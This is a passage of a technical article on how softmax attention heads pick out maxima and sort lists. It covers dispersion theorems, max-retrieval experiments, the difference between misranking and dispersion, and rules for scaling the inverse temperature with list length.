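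Training led to one of two solutions, depending on the initial weights. In some models, removing the second head changed nothing. The first head in these models attends to the next larger number and partly to others above it, and sometimes it attends most to a wrong number. The model still answers correctly, and Gatmiry and colleagues think the MLPs and the unembedding select among the candidates. In other models, removing the second head reduced the share of correctly sorted lists to almost zero. The first head in these models attends to the right number about 86% of the time, and the second about 99.5%.

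The second head appears to use the number that the first head attends to as an upper limit. If the last number is 250 and the first head attends to 270, the second head has to search only between 250 and 270. To test this, the researchers forced the first head to attend to chosen numbers while the last number was 250. The second head usually attended most to a number between 250 and the chosen one, and this number rose as the chosen number rose to about 300. When the chosen number was higher than that, the second head stayed close to 250, perhaps because such distant limits rarely occur in training. The pattern also failed when the chosen number was very close to 250.

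Within such a window, the second head does not have to rank the whole vocabulary correctly. This makes it less of a problem that a narrow head can only approximate the sharp cut over all the numbers.

### Sorting by optimal transport

All these models were trained on whole numbers from a fixed vocabulary. Daneshmand (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport*, proved that a softmax transformer can approximately sort real numbers in lists of any length, using the same weights for every list.

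Optimal transport is the problem of matching two sets of points to minimize a total, here the sum of squared distances. Sorting is the special case in which one set contains the numbers and the other contains their places in the sorted list. Matching 3 to place 1 and 9 to place 2 gives a sum of (3 − 1)² + (9 − 2)² = 53, while the reverse gives 65. Putting a larger number before a smaller one always gives a larger sum than swapping them, so the matching with the smallest sum puts the numbers in rising order.

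Attention by distance alone doesn't produce this matching. Suppose the numbers are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the places are at ⅓, ⅔ and 1. 0.3 is the closest number to all three places, so a sharp head would return 0.3 three times. Softmax makes the weights for each place add up to 1, but nothing makes the weights for each number add up to 1 across the places.

Daneshmand's construction adds an adjustable offset for each number and each place. The weight for number xᵢ and place yⱼ is proportional to

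exp((−(xᵢ − yⱼ)² + uᵢ + vⱼ) / τ)

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the offsets, and τ is the temperature. If too much weight goes to 0.3, its offset falls and the other numbers gain weight. Each layer uses two heads, one to update the offsets of the numbers and one for those of the places. Together they carry out one step of gradient descent, a method that improves a solution by small corrections. The model therefore moves all the numbers towards their places at the same time, layer by layer, instead of writing them one after another.

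The error bound on Daneshmand's project page is, up to a constant factor,

√n · e^(1/τ) / √ℓ

for n numbers and ℓ layers. An earlier version, Daneshmand (2024), in *Provable optimal transport with transformers*, had n^(3/2) in place of √n. Halving the bound takes four times as many layers, and keeping it constant for a list twice as long takes twice as many. The weights can stay the same for every length, but at a fixed depth the guarantee gets weaker as the list grows.

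The bound measures the distance to a softened matching, which approaches a true sort only as τ falls towards 0. But the factor e^(1/τ) in the bound grows as τ falls. The 2024 experiments used τ = 0.005, which makes the factor about 10^87, so the bound is not useful for any realistic depth.

The construction did much better than this in practice. After 2,000 layers with hand-set weights, it turned [0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0] into [0.018, 0.24, 0.50, 0.73], and the same weights sorted eight numbers with errors of at most 0.035.

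Daneshmand also trained a 20-layer model on lists of seven numbers, and it gave good approximations for lists of eight and nine. Both the proof and the training relied on adding extra columns to the input, which supply squared values and leave space for the offsets. Without these columns, the trained model's attention was much further from the correct matching. Sinkhorn's method, a known alternative, needs a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. It is an open question whether softmax layers can come closer to that speed.

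## Why a fixed head loses the maximum in longer lists

Daneshmand's trained sorting model still gave good approximations for lists one or two items longer than those it had trained on. A head that picks out a single item can do much worse when the list becomes a hundred or a thousand times longer, because its weights stay fixed while the number of other items grows.

### Accuracy on lists up to a thousand times longer

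Veličković and colleagues measured this with a task they call max retrieval. Each item has a priority, a random real number between 0 and 1, and belongs to one of ten classes. The model must predict the class of the item with the highest priority. A small MLP turns each item into a vector of width 128, a single softmax head averages these vectors, and a second MLP predicts the class from the average. The query is computed from a random number unrelated to the answer.

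The network trained for 100,000 steps on lists of 5 to 16 items. The researchers mixed the lengths and penalised large weights to help it cope with longer lists. Over ten random starts, its average accuracy was:

| Items in the list | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so at 16,384 items the model is barely better than chance. In plots, the attention weights peak sharply on the maximum for 16 items but spread almost evenly across the longest lists.

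Longer lists are harder here partly because the other items' priorities are closer to the highest one. All priorities lie between 0 and 1, so the average distance between the two highest of n items is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.059 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. Suppose the score rises linearly by δ from the lowest priority to the highest. The other items' weights relative to the top item then add up to about n/δ, so the top item gets at least half the attention only if the list has at most about δ items. For 16,384 items, δ must be about 16,000, but 9.7 would be enough if all the other items had the lowest priority.

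The leaked attention goes to items of all ten classes, and much of it cancels out. This may explain why the network is still right on more than half of lists with 1,024 items.

The exact percentages depend on details of training. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained the same kind of network and got accuracy up to 18.5 points below the published curve under one interpretation of the weight penalty and up to 11.4 points below it under another. Dispersion, the spreading of attention over more and more tokens, is not the only cause of errors, since some of these networks' scores put the items in the wrong order.

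To observe dispersion alone, Mohsenvand set a layer's weights by hand for the card game SET, in which the layer must find two cards on the table that form a set with a third card. The correct pairs always outscore the closest wrong pairs by a fixed amount. The layer made its first errors at 48 cards when its inverse temperature was tuned for 8 cards, and at 256 when it was tuned for 32. Because the scores were still in the right order, only the growing number of pairs can explain these errors.

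### Why every weight shrinks

The lemma behind the dispersion theorem has a short proof. Suppose every score lies between m and M, however long the list is, and let δ = M − m. Each exponential in the softmax then lies between e^(λm) and e^(λM), where λ is the inverse temperature. The denominator is a sum of n such exponentials, so it lies between n·e^(λm) and n·e^(λM). Dividing the smallest possible exponential by the largest possible sum, and the largest by the smallest, gives

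e^(−λδ) / n ≤ aⱼ ≤ e^(λδ) / n

Every weight therefore lies between two fixed multiples of 1/n. With λ = 1 and Gemma 2B's average spread of 5.7, the upper limit is about 300/n.

The theorem of Veličković and colleagues extends this to every head in a transformer that meets certain conditions:

- The temperature is positive and doesn't change with the length of the list.
- The tokens come from a finite vocabulary.
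- The model has a fixed number of layers, each of which is continuous, so that small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output.
- Each head attends to the whole list.
- The list can grow without limit.

A finite vocabulary and a fixed number of layers together limit the scores. The vocabulary gives a finite set of starting vectors, which fit inside a bounded region. A continuous MLP maps a bounded region to another. An attention head outputs a weighted average, which can't lie outside the region that holds the values it averages, no matter how many there are. After any fixed number of layers, the queries and keys are therefore still in bounded regions that don't depend on n, so their dot products have fixed limits m and M. The lemma then applies, and every weight is below a chosen ε once n exceeds e^(λδ)/ε.

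The proof requires only bounded inputs, not a finite vocabulary. Its conclusion therefore also covers the max-retrieval network, where priorities can take infinitely many values but all lie between 0 and 1.

### From a small weight to a wrong answer

A small weight on the maximum doesn't always cause an error, but on some lists it must. Take one 9 followed by n − 1 copies of 5. If a is the weight on the 9, and f(9) and f(5) are what the two tokens pass on, the head outputs

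a · f(9) + (1 − a) · f(5)

As the list grows, a approaches 0 and the head's output approaches f(5), which is its output for a list of only 5s. If the rest of the model is continuous and answers 5 on that list without a tie, it also answers 5 whenever the head's output is close enough to f(5). So beyond some length, the model must get one of the two lists wrong.

Veličković and colleagues finish this argument by rounding *a* to zero once it falls below the precision of the number format. Continuity is enough to finish the argument without rounding. The rounding version also needs some care, because a floating-point format can represent a tiny change in a component that would otherwise be zero.

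These errors can start in lists far too short for the upper limit on the weights to matter. In the average Max-of-4 model, the score step is 1.236 and the scores span about 78, so the limit e^(λδ)/n stays above 1 until the list has around 10^34 tokens. But with uniform copying, a single 9 outweighs at most 140 copies of 5, and only three copies of 8. The full span of scores determines how long a list must be before no token can hold much attention, but the hardest lists produce errors much sooner because those errors depend on the gap between the maximum and the next-highest score.

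The same weakness appears in the output, where changing one token has an effect of at most order 1/n, a limit that tie-breaking heads have to get around. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves this limit layer by layer for the output at the last position when an earlier token changes. The vector at the changed position can differ by a fixed amount. At any other position, a head gives the changed token a weight of order 1/n, so its output changes by an amount of order 1/n. The next layer averages one large difference, weighted by order 1/n, with many differences that are already of order 1/n, so its output also changes by order 1/n.

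Hahn's calculation keeps the attention weights fixed, although changing a token changes its score and therefore the weights. Including the change in weights adds another term of order 1/n, so the result still holds.

Besides fixed weights and bounded position vectors, the limit requires that the operations at each position amplify differences by at most a fixed factor. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang and colleagues point out that layer normalisation in its original form breaks this last condition. It divides a vector by the size of its variation, so if almost all of that variation is a difference of order 1/n, it can restore the difference to full size. Layer normalisation doesn't stop the attention weights from shrinking, since vectors of a fixed length still give bounded scores. A later layer can therefore recover what a token passed on even when the token's weight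 is tiny, at least in exact arithmetic.

For max finding, Hahn's limit means that the outputs for the list with one 9 and the list of 5s grow more alike as both lists get longer, although the right answers differ. Hahn stresses that the result is asymptotic. One can build a transformer that makes no errors up to any chosen length, but its layers, heads or weights have to grow with that length.

Stacking layers can make dispersion worse. Veličković and colleagues consider a model without a causal mask or a residual stream. If attention in one layer of this model becomes completely even, every position receives the same average, so all the scores in the next layer are equal and its attention is even too. A residual stream prevents this collapse because each position also keeps its own vector, and later weight matrices can magnify the remaining differences. Dispersion in one layer may still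 narrow the spread of scores in the next, but the theorem doesn't predict the list length at which each layer fails to pick out the maximum.

### How long the list has to be

Real contexts are finite, so what matters is their length relative to the spread of the scores. The most favourable case for a head is one top token with every rival at the bottom of the range. The top token then has half the attention when there are e^δ rivals (for λ = 1). The spreads that Veličković and colleagues measured on a file of about 4,000 tokens give very different limits:

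| Heads | Score spread | Bottom-scoring rivals that take half the attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, narrowest | 2.28 | 10 |
| Gemma 2B, average | 5.69 | 300 |
| Gemma 2B, widest | 14.78 | 2.6 million |
| Gemma 7B, widest | 32.74 | about 170 trillion |

The widest head in the smaller model could single out one token in a context of a million tokens, and the limit for the widest head in the larger model doesn't matter in practice. The theorem holds for all of these heads, but by itself it doesn't imply that a given model will fail at a given length.

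These figures come from a single file, and other text could produce wider spreads. The δ in the theorem covers every possible input, so it is at least as large as the spread measured on any one of them. In practice, though, the competing items are rarely all at the bottom of the range.

Close rivals can take the attention even if the scores have no fixed limits. According to a lemma of Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, if at least m rivals score no more than Δ below the target, the target's weight is at most

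1 / (1 + m · e^(−Δ))

If 1% of tokens score within 5 of the target, the target can have at most 60% of the attention in a context of 10,000 tokens, and at most 1.5% in a context of a million. For long documents, the fraction of tokens that score close to the target may be a more useful condition than the full spread, because a few very low scores can widen the spread without widening the gap between the target and the tokens closest to it.

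### Which conditions current models meet

Ordinary softmax attention has a fixed positive temperature. This condition no longer holds if the scores are rescaled by list length, or if attention is hard, which corresponds to a temperature of zero. The adaptive temperature that Veličković and colleagues propose delays dispersion, but they say the theorem still applies.

Bounded scores are a realistic assumption, and some newer models come close to building them in. QK norm rescales queries and keys before the head compares them. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, which treats each head separately and then multiplies the components by learned factors. If all those factors are 1, every query and key in a head of width d has length √d, so their dot product divided by √d lies between −√d and √d. For a width of 128, this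 limits the spread of scores to 22.6, which would still let one token hold half the attention against more than 6 billion tokens with the lowest score. The learned factors can raise or lower the limit. Rotary position encoding doesn't affect the limit, because rotating a vector leaves its length unchanged.

Bertsch and colleagues trained 26 language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data to compare such design choices. When they removed QK norm from the Olmo 3 design and moved the layer normalisation to before each component, the score on a long-context benchmark at 32,000 tokens rose by 6 points. Making the opposite changes to the Llama 3 design lowered the score by 3.8 points. We would expect both results if limits on attention scores made attention less sharp, but each comparison changed two things at once, and a benchmark score doesn't show which tokens received attention.

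Many models no longer attend to the whole list in every layer. In Olmo 3, three of every four layers use a sliding window of 4,096 tokens. The number of competing tokens in those layers stops growing at 4,096, so attention can't keep spreading over more tokens as the list grows. But those layers give no attention to a maximum outside the window, and the remaining layers still attend to the whole list. In experiments by Bertsch and colleagues, sliding windows lowered the benchmark score by 1.1 points in a model whose heads had separate keys and values, and by an average of 9 points in models whose heads shared them. A design can therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion and still do worse on long contexts.

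Keeping only the k highest-scoring tokens also limits how many tokens share the attention weight. *DashAttention* (2026) notes that a softmax over those k scores doesn't disperse as the context grows.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover a head whose gap is wide enough that every other item's weight rounds to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic that takes a gap of about 104, and even the average Max-of-4 model has a spread of only 78.

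### When the largest value repeats

The theorem limits the weight on each token, but the answer to Max-of-K is a value, which many tokens can share. Suppose a very long list contains whole numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 63, and the score step is 1.236, as in the average Max-of-4 model. The following is a calculation, not a measurement on a trained model.

Each value makes up about 1/64 of the list. All the copies of 62 together get e^(−1.236), or 0.29, times as much attention as all the copies of 63, the copies of 61 get 0.29² times as much, and so on. The share of attention on the top value is therefore

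1 / (1 + 0.29 + 0.29² + …) ≈ 1 − 0.29 = 0.71

Copies of 63 receive about 71% of the attention, however long the list is. Each copy gets only about 45/n, so every weight approaches zero as n grows, in line with the theorem. With uniform copying at the trained models' average strength of 21.68, the output logit of 63 exceeds that of 62 by about 10.9, so the model answers correctly.

Dispersion of attention over tokens therefore doesn't always imply that the model loses the maximum. It does when the number of tokens carrying the answer stays fixed while the number of rivals grows without limit, as in the list with one 9 among 5s. In max retrieval, the priorities are real numbers that almost never repeat, so only one item is sure to carry the right class.

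Even so, random lists aren't a good test, because 99.96% of lists of 500 such numbers contain a 63. A model that always answered 63 would do just as well.

### Attention measured in language models

The usual measure of dispersion in large models is the entropy of a head's weights, −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ. An even split among m tokens has an entropy of ln m. Since no weight can exceed e^(λδ)/n, the entropy is at least ln n − λδ. If δ is fixed, the entropy eventually grows like ln n, and *DashAttention* defines dispersion as this growth. For a Gemma head with a spread of 5.7 that attends to 4,000 tokens, the entropy is at least 2.6, which is the entropy of an even split among about 13 tokens.

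Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of a sequence and measured the entropy of the heads in its first layer. Entropy increased with the number of items, as the theorem predicts. But they didn't show that any of these heads helps to find the maximum, and a head that averages over its whole context would show the same rise even when working correctly. In the example with repeated numbers, entropy rises by 0.69 with every doubling of the list, but the share of attention on the maximum stays at 71%.

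*From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) reports measurements on other tasks. In long-context models, some heads have an entropy below about 0.00001 for every query, while the entropy of others changes from query to query. An entropy that low leaves less than a millionth of the attention for all tokens other than the top one, so some heads do stay sharp. But they may be attending to one fixed token, which is easier than choosing among items.

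*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found that in contexts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, the 10,000 most-attended positions hold most of the attention on average. The attention is far from evenly spread, but it doesn't come close to selecting a single token.

Training can change the list length at which attention becomes too spread out to pick out the maximum. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), models trained on longer sequences had lower attention entropy at every length tested. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to a fixed set of weights as the list grows, because training on longer sequences produces different weights.

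The most direct evidence comes from Bansal and colleagues, who measured how much attention falls on the relevant tokens. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, either a log of bank transactions with one error or a code repository with a one-line bug. The error stayed the same while the surrounding text grew. The attention figures are averages over all layers and heads:

| Task | Tokens | Attention on the error | Accuracy |
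|---|---|---|---|
| Bank log | 512 | 0.46 | 36% |
| Bank log | 2,536 | 0.22 | 6% |
| Bank log | 5,120 | 0.11 | 2.5% |
| Bank log | 9,560 | 0.04 | 1% |
| Code | 512 | 0.64 | 50% |
| Code | 2,050 | 0.38 | 21.6% |
| Code | 7,450 | 0.26 | 17.2% |
| Code | 10,000 | 0.12 | 10% |

If a head kept the same gap to every rival, the ratio of attention on the error to attention elsewhere would be inversely proportional to length. In the bank logs, this ratio fell 20-fold as length grew 19-fold, and in the code it fell 13-fold as length grew 20-fold. The match is rough at the lengths in between, and an average over all heads can hide a few that behave differently.

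Bansal and colleagues conclude that dilution of attention is the main cause of failure in these tasks. The figures fit that explanation, but the failure could also cause the weak attention. An arithmetic error in a bank log doesn't stand out until the model has checked the sums, so the model may give it little attention partly because it hasn't found it yet.

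## When the highest score belongs to the wrong item

The weak attention in the bank logs and code repositories could cause the errors or result from them. Smaller networks allow a cleaner test. A head can fail to pick out the maximum either through dispersion, where the maximum has the highest score but gets too little of the attention, or through misranking, where another item has the highest score.

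One can distinguish misranking from dispersion by keeping the trained weights and replacing softmax with hard attention. Sharpening multiplies every score by the same positive factor, so it can reduce dispersion but can't correct the order of misranked items.

In the running example, the model answers 8 on [9, 8, 8] because the two 8s together get 55% of the attention. Hard attention puts all the weight on the 9 and corrects the answer. But when a position bonus gives the items of [9, 3, 8] the scores 10, 5 and 11, hard attention picks the 8 too. Three combinations of answers are informative:

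| With softmax | With hard attention | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Attention was too spread out |
| Wrong | Wrong | A wrong item has the highest score |
| Right | Wrong | A wrong item has the highest score, but attention to other items saved the answer |

The second row assumes that the rest of the model answers correctly when it receives an exact copy of the right item. Total accuracy shows only the difference between the number of answers that hard attention corrects and the number it makes wrong.

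### Networks with scores in the right order

Mohsenvand applied this test to networks trained on two tasks and got opposite results. The first task comes from the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour, is the same on all three or different on all three. The networks must decide whether any two cards on the table form a set with a card in hand. Their attention layer scores pairs of cards instead of single cards.

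Six networks trained on tables of 8 cards averaged 72.0% accuracy on tables of 364 cards, and three of them did no better than chance. When hard attention replaced softmax, with the trained weights unchanged, the networks averaged 99.8% and the worst reached 99.0%, so nearly all the errors came from dispersion.

Softmax gets most of the way there if the scores are larger:

| Attention at 364 cards | Average accuracy |
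|---|---|
| Softmax, original scores | 72.0% |
| Scores multiplied by 2 | 83.1% |
| Scores multiplied by 4 | 98.7% |
| Scores multiplied by 8 | 99.7% |
| Hard attention | 99.8% |

The equal-gap formula predicts roughly this pattern. A table of 8 cards has 28 pairs, so if one pair is right, it gets half the attention when its score is ln 27, or about 3.3, above the others. A table of 364 cards has 66,066 pairs and needs a gap of about 11.1. A network that was barely sharp enough for 8 cards would therefore need scores about 3.4 times as large for 364, so doubling them shouldn't be enough, but quadrupling them should be.

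### Networks with scores in the wrong order

The second task was max retrieval, in which the network must give the class of the item with the highest priority. Mohsenvand retrained the softmax network of Veličković and colleagues on lists of up to 16 items and tested it on lists of 4,096. With softmax it was right on 17.6% of lists, and with hard attention on 36.3%. A second set of networks, trained with half the penalty on large weights, reached 32.5% with hard attention.

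Mohsenvand had forecast at least 95% accuracy before the first run. Hard attention helped, so dispersion was part of the problem, but almost two thirds of the answers were still wrong. All the remaining errors were ranking errors.

The cause was a small bias in the scores. Within a class, the score rises with priority. But the network also adds a fixed offset to each class's scores, so an item of a favoured class can outscore a slightly higher-priority item from another class. Across 20 trained networks, the offsets ranged from 1.9 to 6.0 thousandths of the full range of priorities. Mohsenvand calls this a failure of resolution, because the scores are wrong only in their last digits.

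Suppose scores are measured in units of priority, and class B has an offset of 0.003 relative to class A. An A item with priority 0.950 and a B item with priority 0.890 score 0.950 and 0.893, so the A item correctly scores higher, by 0.057. If their priorities are instead 0.999 and 0.997, the B item scores 1.000, which is 0.001 higher than the A item's score even though the A item has the higher priority.

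Sharpening makes the second case worse. If the score before softmax rises by 100 over the full range of priorities, the B item leads by 0.1 and the A item gets 47.5% of the attention. A rise of 1,000 cuts the A item's share to 27%, and a rise of 10,000 cuts it to 0.005%.

### Why the same offset does more harm in a long list

The first pair of items is typical of a list of 16, in which the two highest priorities differ by 0.059 on average. In a list of 4,096, they differ by 0.00024 on average, less than a tenth of the offset in the example.

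A short calculation gives the effect on accuracy. Suppose the true maximum belongs to class k. An item of the same class can't overtake it, because scores within a class are in the right order. An item of class j can overtake it only if class j has a larger offset and the item's priority is within the difference between the two offsets. If there are C equally common classes and n items, the expected number of such items is about n/C times that difference. Let Dₖ be the sum of these differences over all classes with a larger offset than k. The probability that no item overtakes the maximum is then about e^(−nDₖ/C), and the accuracy of hard attention is the average of this over all classes:

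accuracy ≈ (1/C) · (e^(−nD₁/C) + e^(−nD₂/C) + … + e^(−nD_C/C))

With ten classes whose offsets are evenly spaced over a range of 0.003, the formula gives:

| Items | Average distance between the two highest priorities | Calculated accuracy with hard attention |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.059 | 99.1% |
| 256 | 0.0039 | 87.5% |
| 1,024 | 0.00098 | 63.7% |
| 4,096 | 0.00024 | 34.5% |
| 16,384 | 0.00006 | 18.2% |

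The result for 4,096 items is close to the measured 36.3%, although the even spacing is an assumption. The formula would give 43% if the offsets covered a range of 0.0019 instead, and 25% if they covered 0.006. In very long lists, an item of the most favoured class always has the highest score, so accuracy falls to 10%, the same as guessing. Dispersion also lowers accuracy to 10%, so an accuracy curve alone can't show which of the two is the cause.

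Lists of 16 rarely require the network to rank two items that are so close. Mohsenvand says they never do, and gives this as the reason training leaves the offsets in place. In about 5% of random lists of 16, the two highest priorities are within 0.003 of each other, and only some of those pairs belong to different classes and end up in the wrong order. By the formula, removing the offsets would correct about 0.9% of answers at that length, so training puts little pressure on the network to remove them.

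This problem affects lists of whole numbers less. In the average Max-of-4 model, the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by 1.236 however long the list is, so only a bias larger than that can reverse their order. SET is also less affected, because a pair of cards either completes a set or doesn't, and adding cards creates no finer distinctions. This misranking increases with list length when the items are real numbers that get closer together as the list grows.

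### How well the offsets explain the errors

To check the explanation, Mohsenvand measured the score each network gave an item of each class at two priorities near the top of the range, 0.9993 and 0.9998. These measurements gave the ten class offsets in units of priority. For each list length, a simulation then drew 10,240 random lists and picked the item with the highest sum of priority and class offset.

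At 4,096 items, the simulated accuracy was on average within 0.5 percentage points of the measured accuracy with hard attention across the 20 networks, and the correlation between the two was 0.99. The simulation uses only ten offsets from each network, so other irregularities in the scores must matter very little near the top of the range. A cruder forecast, based only on the spread of the offsets, underestimated the list length at which accuracy falls to half.

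This is strong evidence about these 20 retrained networks but weaker evidence about the original ones. With softmax, the retrained networks scored up to 18.5 points below the published curve, so the original networks might have smaller offsets. The 36.3% figure is therefore not an estimate of how the original networks would do with hard attention.

Mohsenvand argues that the offsets aren't a side effect of the weaker training, since a different kind of network, which compares priorities inside the layer, also learned a bias that differed between classes by 1.2 to 2.7 thousandths. Both results come from Mohsenvand, who has made the trained networks and code public.

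### When attention to the runner-up saves the answer

Misranking is also the reason Veličković and colleagues give for not setting a trained model's temperature to zero. They argue that a sharp head needs large weights, which encourage overfitting and so make it more likely that a wrong item gets the highest score. At zero temperature, that item would get all the attention.

They point out that when the maximum doesn't have the highest score, its weight is 0 at zero temperature and 1/n at infinite temperature, with the best value somewhere in between. Suppose a list of 16 has one wrong item that scores 0.1 above the maximum and 14 items that score 3 below it:

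| Inverse temperature λ | Weight on the maximum | Weight on the wrong item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 36% | 39% |
| 2 | 44% | 54% |
| 10 | 27% | 73% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

At every positive λ, the wrong item has more attention weight than the maximum. If the head copies all items equally well, the maximum's own weight isn't enough to make it the output, so a contribution from another source is required.

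In max retrieval, a network can still report the right class when the wrong item has the highest score, because other items of the maximum's class also receive attention. Suppose the wrong item is in class A, and two class B items, the maximum and one other, score 0.1 and 0.5 less than it. At λ = 1, the class B items together get 60% of the attention, so a network that reports the class with the most attention is right. At λ = 10, class A gets 73% and the network is wrong.

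The OV circuit can also correct the choice. In Callum McDougall's sorting model, attending to a number z also raises the output logit of y, the smaller number that should come next. With the earlier invented figures, y has the higher logit despite getting only 45% of the attention. Hard attention would give z all the weight, and z would then have a logit of 10 to y's 4. A drop in accuracy under hard attention can therefore mean that the model relies on a mixture of items, and its original answers may have been right.

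The warning holds for individual lists, but hard attention can still raise overall accuracy. In Mohsenvand's max-retrieval networks, it roughly doubled accuracy at 4,096 items, so it must have corrected many more answers than it made wrong. At that length, softmax spreads attention over so many items of all ten classes that attention to the runner-up rarely makes the answer right. In shorter lists, softmax is right much more often and leaves fewer errors to correct, so hard attention could help less or even lower accuracy.

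## Ways to keep the choice sharp as lists grow

Hard attention eliminates dispersion, but gradient descent can't train it, and it gives a wrong item all the weight whenever that item has the highest score. A milder remedy is to increase the inverse temperature λ as the list grows. How fast λ must increase depends on how many other items have scores close to the highest one.

### Counting the rivals near the top

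In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) start from a gap-counting function N(t), the number of tokens whose scores are within t of the highest, including the top token. In the running example, the scores are 1.5, 4.5 and 2.5, so N(t) is 1 when t < 2, 2 when 2 ≤ t < 3, and 3 when t ≥ 3.

A token at gap t gets e^(−λt) times the weight of the top token. Attention stays sharp if this factor shrinks faster than N(t) grows. The critical scale Λ marks the boundary:

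Λ = the largest value of ln N(t) / t, over all t > 0

In the example, (ln 2)/2 is 0.347 and (ln 3)/3 is 0.366, so Λ is 0.366. Both rivals together set this limit, rather than the closer one alone.

Hayase and Karakida proved that the difference between the two largest weights vanishes in long lists if λ grows more slowly than Λ. If λ grows faster than Λ, the top token ends up with all the attention. The theorem doesn't depend on where the scores come from.

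Their proof also gives a bound for a single list. The sum of all the weights relative to the top token is

1 + R = λ ∫ e^(−λt) N(t) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity

By the definition of Λ, N(t) is at most e^(Λt), so for λ above Λ the integral is at most λ/(λ − Λ). The leak is therefore at most Λ/λ, or 10% when λ is ten times Λ. At λ = Λ, at least a third of the attention leaks, because the rivals within the critical gap together have at least half the weight of the top token.

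Using attention scores from the language model Qwen-7B-Chat, Hayase and Karakida found that the top token's median weight was about 0.001 at a tenth of Λ, 0.42 at Λ and 0.96 at four times Λ.

If two tokens tie for the highest score, Λ is infinite because no temperature can separate equal scores. Max-of-K doesn't require separating them, so the critical scale is the right measure only when the head has to pick out a single token.

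### Why the published rules disagree

Researchers have proposed making λ grow as √(log n), log n, or (log n)². Each rule fits a different arrangement of scores.

The log n rule holds for lists whose rivals all have the same gap. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies tokens that each score 1 with themselves and ρ with every other token. The count N(t) jumps from 1 to n at a gap of 1 − ρ, so Λ is ln n/(1 − ρ). The paper proves that attention changes abruptly at this value. Below it, each token averages over the whole list, and above it, each token attends only to itself. Both are failures in a language model, whose tokens need to exchange information, but a head that looks for a maximum should be above the threshold. The log n rule also holds if the gaps vary within a fixed range.

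The square root arises when the scores are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The highest of n such scores is about σ√(2 ln n) above the average. Just below that score, N(t) grows roughly as e^(t√(2 ln n)/σ), so Λ is about √(2 ln n)/σ. A smaller increase in λ is enough because the scores spread out as the list grows.

The squared logarithm comes from YaRN, a method for extending the context of a trained model. YaRN multiplies both queries and keys by 1 + 0.1 ln(n/n₀), where n is the context length and n₀ the training length, so the scores are multiplied by the square of that factor. By gap counting, this rate would be right if all the rivals shared a gap that shrank as 1/log n. The correction is modest at realistic lengths, multiplying the scores by 1.8 when the context is 32 times the training length.

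### What three kinds of list require

The same definition gives very different answers for three kinds of list that a head might search for a maximum. The figures below are calculations, not measurements or results from Hayase and Karakida.

| List | N(t) | Critical scale Λ | Growth from 16 to 4,096 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct whole numbers without gaps, score step s | 1 + t/s, rounded down | 0.69/s | None |
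| One maximum, every rival at gap g | 1 below g, then n | ln(n)/g | 3 times |
| Random real numbers from 0 to 1, scores rising linearly by δ | About 1 + nt/δ | About 0.69(n + 1)/δ | About 240 times |

In the first list, extra numbers go below the existing ones, so each new rival is further from the maximum. In the second, every extra token is as strong a rival as the others. In the third, the range stays fixed and new numbers fall between the old ones. The last row uses the average spacing, but in a random list the closest rival can be much closer than that. Λ therefore varies from list to list, though its typical size still grows in proportion to n.

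A theorem in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports the third result. For a fixed query and keys drawn at random from the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, the critical inverse temperature grows as n^(2/(d−1)). In three dimensions that is order n, which matches the third result exactly because the dot product of a fixed direction with a random point on an ordinary sphere is uniformly distributed. In five dimensions it grows only as √n, since fewer keys lie very close to the query. Bruno and colleagues also conclude that the rival laws don't contradict one another, because they reflect different arrangements of scores.

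If scores rise linearly with priority, max retrieval matches the third list. Log n scaling then triples λ as the list grows from 16 to 4,096 items, but λ would have to grow about 240-fold to keep the choice sharp. Log n scaling should therefore delay dispersion but not prevent it.

A curved score could avoid the problem. If an item with priority x scored −a·ln(1 − x), the two highest scores would be a apart on average, whatever the list's length. But such scores rise without limit as x approaches 1, and training on lists of 16 does little to make a network's scores follow this curve near the top of the range.

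### When soft attention can imitate hard attention

*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, by Yang and colleagues, proves that softmax can approximate any average-hard transformer that has no layer normalisation. The theorem relies only on γ(n), the smallest gap between a highest score and a lower one on inputs of length n. The temperature has to be somewhat lower than γ(n) and may change with the length of the input, but the weights stay the same as in the original transformer.

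Gap counting shows how far such a guarantee can overshoot the required scale. For a single list with smallest gap γ, the critical scale Λ is at least 0.69/γ and at most ln(n)/γ. A proof that uses only γ has to cover the upper limit, where every rival is at the smallest gap. For distinct whole numbers, its scale therefore grows logarithmically with n, although a constant scale is enough. For real numbers, it gives no usable temperature, because γ(n) has no positive lower limit. Rounding the numbers to a fixed grid would restore a positive lower limit, but it would also treat close numbers as ties.

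### Scaling the scores by log n

Hayase and Karakida describe Scalable-Softmax as multiplying every score by s·ln n, where n is the number of tokens and each head learns its own s. Since e^(s·ln n) equals n^s, a token whose original score is g below the top score gets n^(−sg) times the top token's weight. If all n − 1 other tokens are at that gap, their combined share of the attention tends to 0 as n grows when sg is above 1, and to 100% when sg is below 1. At sg = 1.5, their share is about 1% for 10,000 tokens.

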